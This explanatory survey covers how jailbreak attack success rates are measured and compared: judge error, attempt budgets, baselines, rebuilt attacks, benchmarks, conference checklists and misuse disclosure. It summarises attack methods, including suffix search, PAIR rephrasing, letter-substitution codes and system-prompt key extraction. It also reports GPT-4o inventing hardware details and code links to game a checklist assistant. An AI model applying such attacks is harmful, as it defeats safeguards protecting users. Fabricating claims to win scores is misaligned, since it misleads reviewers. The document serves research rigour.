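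A judge's mistakes bias the ASR in a predictable way. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still produce a false difference between their attack success rates (ASRs). In its example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each, but the expected ASR is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. These figures would result if the judge recognized 90% of successes and counted 30% of failures as successes on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second.

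Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often labeled one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may benefit from similar errors, because they can provoke rambling responses that judges count as successes.

False positives also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would produce an ASR of 39.5% after 50 independent attempts per request, even if the attack never worked. Checking a judge on single responses therefore doesn't show that it is accurate enough for an experiment that keeps the best of 50 attempts.

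### When two scores are comparable

In a paper that NeurIPS accepted to its position paper track in 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) meaningful. The two percentages have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each has to measure its own quantity accurately. They liken a breach of the first condition to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

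To make clear what an attack success rate (ASR) measures, Chouldechova and colleagues ask authors to specify what counts as success, which wider population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker may do. They found that papers often defined ASR ambiguously and that published code often left out the calculation.

Their main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues that proposes an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack changes the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request unchanged. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2-13B-Chat, against 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while GCG got one response after a 500-step search. A request with a 1% chance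 of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. A closer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out where the 89% came from. They took the same 100 requests, used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and collected 49 responses per request at every setting. With one response per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. With the best of 49, it rose as the output became more random. The added randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to slightly above it, which was enough to make at least one success in 49 attempts likely. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from counting the best of many random responses.

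Repeating the unmodified request is therefore the baseline to beat whenever an attack gets several attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2-7B, using 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. With 50 highly random responses sampled per request, they got an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's comparison had scored 88% with about as many attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

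The 83% may itself be inflated, because Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the 160 requests were not harmful, so a model that answers them has not failed. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one that clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests that were mostly much more harmful. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2-7B a hundred times, unmodified and at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, all three judges had scored this model at 0%. With a hundred, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. A judge that wrongly counted just 0.7% of responses as successes could produce the 50% figure without any real successes. An informal manual check put the rate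 at about 42%. Although the check followed no written criteria, it suggests that repetition does work on a good share of requests.

They also showed that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, while nested fiction scored 32% with one response. When the researchers gave nested fiction five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Both gaps are well outside the sampling error for 50 requests. But cutting the searches also reduced rewriting's starting points, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

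Neither version of that comparison is the correct one. Counting five responses for each method leaves out other computation, since rewriting also calls the target model to reword and check its prompts, and other attacks do most of their computation before they request a response. The most informative report plots each method's ASR as attempts increase and lists the other model calls and computation beside the plot, so that readers can see where the curves cross.

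All this applies to papers that claim one attack or model is better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. One convincing example is enough for that, and a careful judge matters much more than a long list of baselines.

### One attack, many settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the prompt template, and a paper's headline result often comes from the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this hides by testing two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. For PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request, they combined the three published templates with one, two or three rounds. For bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-substitution code and then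 sends the request in that code, they tried 36 combinations of the number of letters changed and the number of teaching examples.

| Attack and target model | Settings tested | Best setting | Average setting | Broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
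| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues want every paper on an attack with adjustable settings to report all three percentages. They also propose a sensitivity score, (best − average)/best, which is 0 when all settings do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. The score is 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral-7B and at least 0.80 for bijection learning on every model.

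The average depends on which settings the researchers put in the grid, so adding useless ones would lower it. The last column has a different problem, since an attacker who tries nine settings also gets at least nine attempts. Some of the rise from 69% to 88% may come from the extra attempts, and the researchers could have measured how much by repeating the best setting nine times.

The bijection results also show why a table needs a row for no attack. On all three models, the highest score came from a code that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the prompt was plain English preceded by some teaching examples. Maple and colleagues give no success rate for the unmodified requests, so it is unclear whether the code contributed anything to the 81% on Mistral-7B or whether that model would have answered most of the requests anyway.

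Their main complaint still holds despite these objections. PAIR scored from 17% to 69% on Mistral-7B, depending on the template and the number of rounds. Researchers who tune their own attack but run PAIR at an arbitrary setting can make it look like a weak or strong competitor without misreporting anything.

### Rebuilding published attacks

The value of a baseline also depends on how well a team reproduces it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, including variants, in a common software framework. One agent planned the work from the paper, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original code. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

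The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack with the original paper's requests, target model and judge where they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published results. That average makes the match look closer than it was, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than ten points.

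Fang and colleagues also gave a rebuilt attack another round of repair if it fell more than ten points short of the published result, but not if it overshot. In the six hardest cases, the repairs shrank the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published results, which is still close. The largest overshoot came partly from better handling of retries, so that rebuilt version was probably a stronger attack than the original.

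The researchers rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code, and the code made a large difference. The versions built from the paper alone averaged 66.5%, those built with the code averaged 86.3%, and the papers had reported 77.0%. The five were not a random sample, since the researchers chose some of them for their large gains. Still, one attack gained 48.6 points from details that its paper left out. A team that rebuilds a competitor's attack from the paper alone may therefore be comparing its own attack with a weaker version of the original.

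Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks in one framework against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. Success depended heavily on the pairing of attack and model. One attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% of the time, while six others never succeeded. The average ASR against GPT-OSS-120B was only 9.1%, but one attack reached 82%. The best general strategy also varied by model. On GPT-5.1, attacks that draw several candidate prompts and keep the best did better than attacks that adapt to the target's replies, by 50.9% to 26.8%. On GPT-4, the adaptive attacks did better, by 71.5% to 45.0%.

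These results are much easier to compare than scores from 30 separate papers, but they don't control for effort, because each attack ran with the number of attempts used in its own paper. In the slides for their ICML 2026 presentation, Fang and colleagues leave selecting attacks under a fixed budget to future work.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewing guides mention comparisons only in general terms. According to the summary in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), AAAI, another large AI conference, asks whether a paper uses appropriate baselines and metrics; ICML asks whether the evaluation criteria make sense for the problem; and the main language-processing conferences ask whether the baselines are strong. A careful reviewer could read any of these questions as a reason to check attempt budgets, but another could be satisfied by a long list of baselines.

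Reviewers across machine learning increasingly ask for more experiments. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to extract and sort the criticisms in 299,168 ICLR reviews. Complaints about the scope of experiments grew from 13% of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 18% in the 2027 cycle, and complaints about statistical rigor grew from 2% to 7%. The growing attention to statistical rigor should help attack papers, which often test 50 or 100 requests. But the data cover every topic, and the cause of the change is uncertain because ICLR has changed its review form several times and a detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews as containing AI-written or AI-edited text.

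Gusev also found that reviewers of the same paper increasingly raise the same problems. Between two ICLR reviews of a paper, the share of problems on the shorter list that also appear on the longer one rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review now adds about 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1. If most reviewers ask for newer models, this trend makes it a little less likely that any of them will notice that two attacks had different numbers of attempts. This is an inference, since Gusev did not study attack papers separately or count complaints about budgets.

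Some of the additions that reviewers wanted from the red-teaming paper by Li and colleagues would have helped more than others. Crescendo, the automated multi-turn attack, would have made the comparison with human red teamers fairer, because they also attacked over multiple turns. More single-turn attacks would mostly have added similar results, and another base model would have repeated the same unequal comparison.

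Tests on newer models are worth requesting when a paper makes claims about current systems. DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, scored 42% on GPT-4 in the rebuilt version by Fang and colleagues and 0% on GPT-5.1. The two tests used different judges, but a drop that large probably reflects the change of model. Adding a newer model doesn't fix an unfair comparison, however, and it can take more messages than fixing the comparison would. If the detective-novel team adds three models and runs three methods on each, at ten messages for each of 100 novels, it has to send 9,000 messages, while asking the missing plain questions on its original model would take 900.

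The rewards for running those 900 are mixed. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a reviewer's overall rating correlates most strongly with the contribution score, followed by the soundness score. The correlation covers papers on all topics, and reviewers who like a paper may score everything higher. A fair baseline that cuts an attack's lead from 65 points to 30 improves soundness but makes the contribution look smaller. Showing that the attack works on an extra model can help both. Authors who expect reviewers to give contribution the most weight therefore have a reason to add the model before the baseline.

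Researchers disagree about whether public reviewing compels authors to run unnecessary experiments. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, about 33% of respondents agreed that it does, and 29% disagreed. The survey included no question about which experiments they had in mind.

### What shared benchmarks add

Reviewers judge one paper at a time, so they can't make two teams use the same test. Shared benchmarks give teams the same test, and three from 2024 became common reference points. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, provided scoring instructions in response to tests that counted a useless answer as a success merely because it was not a refusal. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, combined a fixed set of requests with classifiers trained to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, added standard threat models and required people who submit attacks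 to release their prompts.

Each of these removes some reasons for two papers to disagree, but none requires authors to report every setting they tried. A team can also give the StrongREJECT instructions to a different model, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and the original checks of the judge's accuracy then no longer apply.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an organization that develops shared tests for AI systems, tested eight downloadable models with 264 requests covering eleven kinds of harm. The researchers sent every request in its original form and again after applying jailbreaks, and used the same judge and standard of harm for both, so every result has a no-attack baseline. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them.

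Some results look different when compared with a baseline. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% (three of 192 responses) without an attack to 16.67% with one. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. An attack success rate of about 17% therefore represents a serious failure in the first category and no added effect in the second. Three of the eight models were safer under attack than without it. MLCommons can't yet say whether these models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the altered requests, or gave responses that the judge scored incorrectly.

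The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Compared with human labels on a calibration set, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses in that set and mostly agreed, but a single person labeled the other 819. The 37.9% rate cannot apply to the benchmark's own responses, because the expected unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9%, and the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The calibration responses were presumably harder to judge. The judge's error rate on the responses that produced the published results is therefore unknown.

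MLCommons also reports that it could not always reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers. It used its own models and its own definition of harm, whereas Fang and colleagues, who found a close match, had copied each paper's target model and, usually, its judge. The two projects suggest that published success rates can mostly be reproduced under the original conditions but often change a good deal under others. A new paper that copies an old attack's percentage into its table, instead of running the attack again, is probably making an unfair comparison.

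Unlike the 2024 benchmarks, the MLCommons benchmark keeps its attacks, altered prompts and judge configuration private. MLCommons wants to avoid publishing working jailbreaks and to stop developers from training their models on the test. As a result, researchers who develop a new attack cannot run the same test, and reviewers cannot ask them to.

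## Matching claims to evidence

An abstract can exaggerate the results of even a fair, well-measured experiment. Suppose the detective-novel team opens its paper with: "We show that crossword clues defeat the safety training of language models, exposing users of AI products to serious harm." The team tested one small model on 100 novels, so nearly every phrase goes beyond the evidence.

Hurried readers will take "language models" to mean that the attack works on all models, where cautious readers would assume only some. The team trained this model's refusals itself, and a commercial developer with far more data may have trained refusals that are harder to bypass. Testing more models supports a broader claim only if the models differ from one another. Even then, the claim can go out of date, as it did for the nested-fiction attack when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.

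A claim about "AI products" goes even further beyond the evidence, because it covers things the team didn't test. The company that runs a product adds standing instructions to the model, and may also filter messages, watch for suspicious accounts or replace the model without changing its name.

The claim of "serious harm" has the least support, because an ASR doesn't measure whether a leaked answer would do harm. The judge in this experiment checks only whether a reply names the right culprit, which anyone can find in the last chapter of the novel. A leaked answer does harm only if the person asking could not easily have found it elsewhere and is able and willing to act on it. With dangerous requests, it also matters whether the answer is correct, which an ASR doesn't measure either. A reply can be specific and convincing but wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice.

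The experiment does support this claim: "We trained one small language model to refuse to reveal the endings of detective novels. Using crossword clues, we obtained the correct ending for 70 of 100 novels (95% confidence interval 61% to 79%) within ten messages per novel. When we asked the plain question once per novel, we obtained 5."

The new version is longer and less exciting, but it gives the model, the test set and the number of attempts allowed. It also shows that the two methods got different numbers of messages, which a reviewer can object to. The team can still say it suspects that commercial models have the same weakness, as long as it presents this as a reason for more research and not as a result.

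### How often security papers overreach

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security. One, the surrogate fallacy, is applying findings from particular models to other models, or to all of them, without testing. Another, model ambiguity, is describing a model too vaguely for anyone to identify the exact version. Others include leaking test data into training data and using labels that a language model assigned and nobody checked.

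The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security and four leading software-engineering conferences. Roughly half are about the security or safety of language models, and the others use language models for tasks such as finding software bugs. None come from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so the figures are a useful comparison for machine-learning conferences but don't measure how common these faults are there.

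Two researchers rated each paper independently and then discussed their differences. Their average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To protect reputations, Evertz and colleagues do not say which papers had which pitfalls, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings.

Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or in part, but that could be as minor as a missing version number. Model ambiguity fully affected 53 papers and partly affected another nine. The surrogate fallacy, which is more serious, appeared in 34 papers, including 19 partial cases and one that the raters considered only likely.

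Authors discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely present in their papers. None discussed model ambiguity, as expected, since an author who noticed it would normally add the version number. Excluding that pitfall, they discussed about 21%. They acknowledged the surrogate fallacy in five of the 34 affected papers and unchecked machine-made labels in nine of 15, so they seem much more alert to bad labels than to overgeneralization.

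### What a model's name leaves out

Evertz and colleagues also tested whether vague model names matter in practice. They put a secret key in each model's standing instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the reply, so scoring did not require judging what counts as harmful.

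| Name of the model | ASR for each version tested, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

A paper that reported an attack on "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have used either version, and the newer one revealed the key about three and a half times as often as the older one. Researchers therefore can't assume that updates only remove vulnerabilities. The other differences are much smaller, and with about 1,000 attempts per version, chance could easily explain those for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

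For models that anyone can download, the test covered quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 18% of attempts at full precision and in 70% at two bits per number. Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable, but the rate for Llama 2 7B from the same source fell from 6.1% to 1.6%. Stating the precision is not always enough, because two four-bit copies of CodeLlama from different sources had rates of 15% and 58%.

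All of these models are old. Assuming that current models differ by similar amounts would itself be a surrogate fallacy, and the researchers offer their results only as illustrations. But the remedy takes only a few lines of text. The researchers recommend that authors report the exact model version and how and when they accessed it. For downloadable models, they also recommend reporting the precision and the identifier of the specific files. Someone who attacks a chatbot through its public website may not be able to see the version, and then the date is the best available substitute.

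### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS asks authors whether their claims match their results as part of a 16-question checklist in its 2026 paper template. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. "N/A" can mean that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. The checklist doesn't count toward the page limit, but NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper that leaves it out. Reviewers and area chairs see the answers, and the conference publishes the final version of the checklist with each accepted paper.

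Five of the questions bear most directly on whether the evidence supports the claims.

| Item | What it asks | What follows from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope? | The guidelines warn that reviewers will not take it well |
| Limitations | Does the paper discuss its limitations? | The authors admit to limitations that the paper does not discuss |
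| Reproducibility | Does the paper disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results? | The same warning as for claims, if the paper has experiments |
| Open data and code | Can readers get the data and code, with adequate instructions? | Acceptable, unless the code is central to the contribution |
| Statistical significance | Does the paper report error bars or something equivalent? | Acceptable with a good reason, such as the cost of more runs |

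Answering "no" to a question on the NeurIPS checklist is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS tells reviewers to use the checklist as an aid, and to reward authors for being candid about limitations instead of punishing them. It also warns authors that, although they may fear that admitting a limitation will lead to rejection, the outcome could be worse if a reviewer finds one they hid. It is unknown how many reviewers follow this advice.

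Hardly any author will answer "no" to the question about claims, since that would mean admitting that the abstract is misleading. The question can still help if it makes authors reread the abstract. Its guidelines say that claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalize, and the phrase "language models" in the detective-novel team's first sentence does not. The guidelines on limitations also prompt authors to consider whether they tested on only a few datasets or with only a few runs.

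Under the statistical item, authors should say which source of variation their error bars capture, but they can still answer "yes" if the bars reflect only the choice of test requests. The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, which happens easily with high success rates. For 48 successes out of 50, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 91% to 101%.

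Another checklist question, on computing resources, is whether the project used more computation than the paper reports, for instance in failed or preliminary experiments. The checklist has no more direct question about how much work went into developing an attack.

None of the 16 questions covers the threat model, the attempt budget or the judge's error rate. A team could describe its method accurately, publish its code and answer "yes" to every question in good faith, even if its reproducible result came from an unfair comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response.

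### What ICML and ICLR require

ICML and ICLR leave more to the authors. ICML's 2026 author instructions contain no such checklist. They encourage authors to submit code, and state that reproducibility and easy access to code will count in the decision. ICML expects papers in the main technical track to include a statement on the work's impact, but exempts position papers.

For its 2026 cycle, ICLR strongly encouraged authors to add a paragraph on reproducibility but did not require one. For its 2027 cycle, with papers due in September 2026, ICLR requires authors to explain how they used language models in their research and writing. This disclosure could help readers of attack papers when a language model wrote the attacks or judged the responses. Code remains optional, and reviewers do not have to look at it.

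Of the three conferences, only NeurIPS makes every author answer specific questions about claims, limitations and error bars. ICML puts more pressure on authors to release code, because doing so can improve a paper's chances there. NeurIPS says reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code. The pressure to release code is good for most research, but in attack research it also rewards authors for publishing a working attack.

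### Testing an automated checklist assistant

Reviewers have little time to verify 16 answers per paper, and a language model might help. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested this with authors who were preparing submissions to NeurIPS 2024. GPT-4 read each paper along with the authors' answers to the 15 questions then on the checklist. For each question, it wrote feedback and gave a score indicating whether the authors needed to improve anything. Participation was voluntary, and reviewers never saw the results.

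The researchers got 539 responses to a survey at registration, and authors then made 234 submissions covering 184 different papers. The assistant flagged at least eight of the 15 questions as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half. Because it flagged so much in every submission, it is of little use for picking out careless papers, though its comments may still help authors.

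Only 63 people completed surveys both before and after using the assistant. Of these, 70% found the feedback useful, and 70% said they would change their paper or checklist because of it. Their initial expectations were similar to those of people who didn't complete the second survey, but satisfied users may still have been more likely to reply. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

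The 70% is the share who said they intended to make changes, and many of those changes were to the checklist itself. Of 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications of the checklist answers and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned improving the discussion of limitations, and at most two mentioned standard errors.

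Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of them they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists but not the papers, so it is unclear how much the research or its presentation improved. For instance, three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes", but they may not have added error bars to their papers.

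To see how easily authors could game the assistant, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications but not the papers. It got three rounds of feedback and kept its best-scoring version for each question. The researchers then scored each chosen version three more times so that a single lucky score wouldn't inflate the result. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases, GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware or a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant gave these inventions full marks.

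A current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but dishonest authors would have newer models too. An assistant that reads only the text of a paper also cannot check whether the hardware existed. Human reviewers could catch a fake web address by opening it, but NeurIPS doesn't require them to read supplementary material and tells them to be wary of outside links.

A completed checklist is weak evidence that a paper is rigorous. It can help honest authors notice something they forgot, and it puts their answers on record. If authors state that their code reproduces every result and it doesn't, later readers can point to a specific false statement.

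Rerunning the work is the surest way to check a claim, and NeurIPS 2026 has a new track for researchers who do so. *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites replications, including failed ones, and tests of whether claims published since 2025 hold in new settings. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A study testing a published jailbreak on ten other models would fit well. The organizers admit in *MLRC 2026* that a field that prizes novelty does not easily reward such work.

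### A stricter rule for safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) propose making reproducibility compulsory for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, falls below some danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check, because companies withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions behind them.

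The rule would cover only some attack papers. A paper that only reports a 70% success rate is descriptive and so out of scope. A paper that concludes from this rate that a leading model's safeguards are inadequate would probably be in scope, as would any paper that tests for certain dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

It makes sense to require stronger evidence for claims that a model is safe than for claims that an attack succeeded. Another researcher can often confirm a successful jailbreak in minutes if the prompt is published. A report that red teamers found nothing is harder to assess, because its value depends on how skilled they were, how long they tried and what access they had. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the testing was inadequate.

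Authors would list each safety claim in an inventory and state which version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which safeguards and scoring steps were in place, and what remains uncertain. Five new checklist questions would enforce this. The first is whether the paper makes a safety claim, and most authors could answer "no" and skip the rest. The others cover the level of disclosure, the materials provided, the scope and the confidence intervals. They explicitly include the judge's specification and the model version, which the current checklist does not.

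Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest introducing the inventory and questions in the first year, private review of sensitive material in the second, and public labels and penalties in the third. Penalties would range from a request for revision to desk rejection for authors who claim confidentiality in bad faith.

Much of the evidence that Vishwarupe and colleagues present concerns company reports, which NeurIPS does not review. For example, they cite an index of company transparency on which developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. A company that dislikes the new rule could publish its safety claims on its own website instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim if the company cannot meet the standard even in private. The reply is plausible, but it holds only as long as companies value a NeurIPS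 paper more than they mind the scrutiny.

### When the evidence is itself dangerous

The main objection to any such rule is that publishing the evidence may cause harm. Other researchers need the full attack to rerun it, but a prompt that gets dangerous help from a model also works for criminals. A company can patch a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks for both enough information to reproduce the results and safeguards on the release of high-risk models, and these requests can conflict.

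Under the proposal, the strength of a claim depends on the level of access to its evidence. Public release is the default and supports a claim in full. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary and an explanation of what the authors held back. This supports a strong but qualified claim. If even private review is impossible, authors may mention the result as context but cannot use it to argue that a model is safe to release. A paper can mix these levels, for example by publishing results on a public test set and sharing results on a private one only with the panel.

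Private review has a long history in medicine, where ethics boards see patient data that they never publish. The proposed NeurIPS pilot would take at most five papers a year, a tiny fraction of the conference's submissions. Few people are qualified to serve on the panel, and many of them work with the companies whose claims they would judge. The proposal excludes anyone who has collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years, which makes the panel more independent but harder to fill.

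A panel's approval is also less useful to science than publishing the attack would be. The panel can confirm that the attack worked as described, but other researchers would still have to rebuild it from the paper before they could use it as a baseline or build a defense against it. Rebuilt versions are often weaker than the original.

Most attack papers don't need a panel, because much of the evidence is safe to publish. The model version, the attempt budget, the judge's instructions and error rate, and a list of which requests succeeded are usually of little use to a criminal, but they let a reader recompute the success rate and see whether the comparison was fair. The authors can then share the working prompts only with researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. NeurIPS already accepts limited access for closed models, provided that other researchers have some way to verify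 the results. Its guidelines do not mention attack prompts, but the same reasoning applies to them.

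## Writing about misuse and disclosure

Withholding a working prompt protects people only if readers can't reconstruct the attack from the rest of the paper. Authors therefore have to consider misuse when they decide what to publish, and then explain their reasoning to readers. Nearly every attack paper is dual use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes, so readers learn almost nothing from an admission that someone could misuse the attack.

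A useful discussion covers who could use the attack, what it adds to methods already public, which defenses exist, what the authors are releasing and withholding, and whom they told before publishing. Some of this should already appear elsewhere in the paper, since the threat model describes the access an attacker needs and comparison with a fair baseline measures how much the new attack adds.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that answers readers' questions about its forthcoming novels but refuses to reveal the endings. The detective-novel team tries its crossword clues on 20 of these novels and gets 12 endings. Leaked endings could now cost the publisher sales, so the team adds a paragraph on misuse:

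> We found a vulnerability in language models. Malicious actors could misuse our method, but we believe the benefits for AI safety outweigh the risks. We hope our findings will encourage developers to build more robust models.

The team could paste this into almost any attack paper without changing a word. A specific version would look more like this:

> Anyone with a web browser can use this attack. Older rewording tricks, which are already public, got 3 of the 20 endings, also with ten messages per novel. A filter that blocks replies naming the culprit stopped 11 of the 12 leaks but also blocked 4% of ordinary replies. We are publishing our method and success rates, but not the prompts or replies for novels that are not yet on sale. We told the publisher on 2 March, and it removed the endings from the chatbot's files on 20 April. The attack got none when we repeated it on 24 April.

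A reviewer can dispute this version, for instance by pointing out that a determined reader could probably rebuild the prompts from the published method, so withholding them protects less than it seems to. In this case the publisher's fix matters far more than withholding the prompts, and the paragraph gives the dates that show the fix came first.

### From a compulsory statement to a checklist question

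In 2020, NeurIPS began to require an impact statement in every paper, covering the work's good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the instructions were confusing about how the statement could affect acceptance. According to the conference's FAQ, NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

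The rule lasted one year. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Ethics Statements* that the 2021 program chairs found authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The chairs replaced the statement with an item on the new checklist: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to make room, but authors could use that page for something else, such as another experiment, instead of discussing misuse.

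NeurIPS has kept roughly this arrangement. The *2025 FAQ for Authors* says that authors don't need a separate section but should still consider negative impacts. In 2026, according to the *Main Track Handbook*, the conference's code of ethics covers the effects of research on society and informs the checklist. For another track, the *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* tell reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms.

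ICML still expects an impact statement in main-track papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics*, last updated in July 2025, asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods and to explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks. They may omit speculative risks, such as unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose method, but few attack papers qualify for this exception because misuse of an attack is a direct and foreseeable risk. In recent years, ICLR has encouraged but not required authors to add an ethics statement.

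Neither the 2021 NeurIPS question nor ICML's page mentions telling the owner of a vulnerable system. A team could satisfy both with a thoughtful paragraph about misuse and still publish without warning the company whose product it broke.

### What authors wrote

The 2020 rule produced a statement for nearly every accepted paper. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and found a median length of 138 words. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt, read the 361 shorter statements by hand, and concluded that 185 (10%) were in effect opt-outs. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 had a statement of 4,337 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on the analysis in it.

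The statements leaned toward the positive. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this test is crude, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen broader impact statements. Some named misuse by malicious actors, such as spreading fake news. Others argued that their work only improved on existing methods and so gave nobody a new ability. This argument is also common in security, where researchers can test it by comparing a new attack with older ones. If the older attacks succeed in 3 of 20 cases and the new one succeeds in 12, the new attack adds to what attackers can do. It may do so even when the success rates are equal, if it is cheaper or needs less skill.

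Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at who was supposed to deal with the harms. In 72 statements (24%), authors at least implied who might be responsible, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers. In another 22, they made recommendations without saying who should carry them out.

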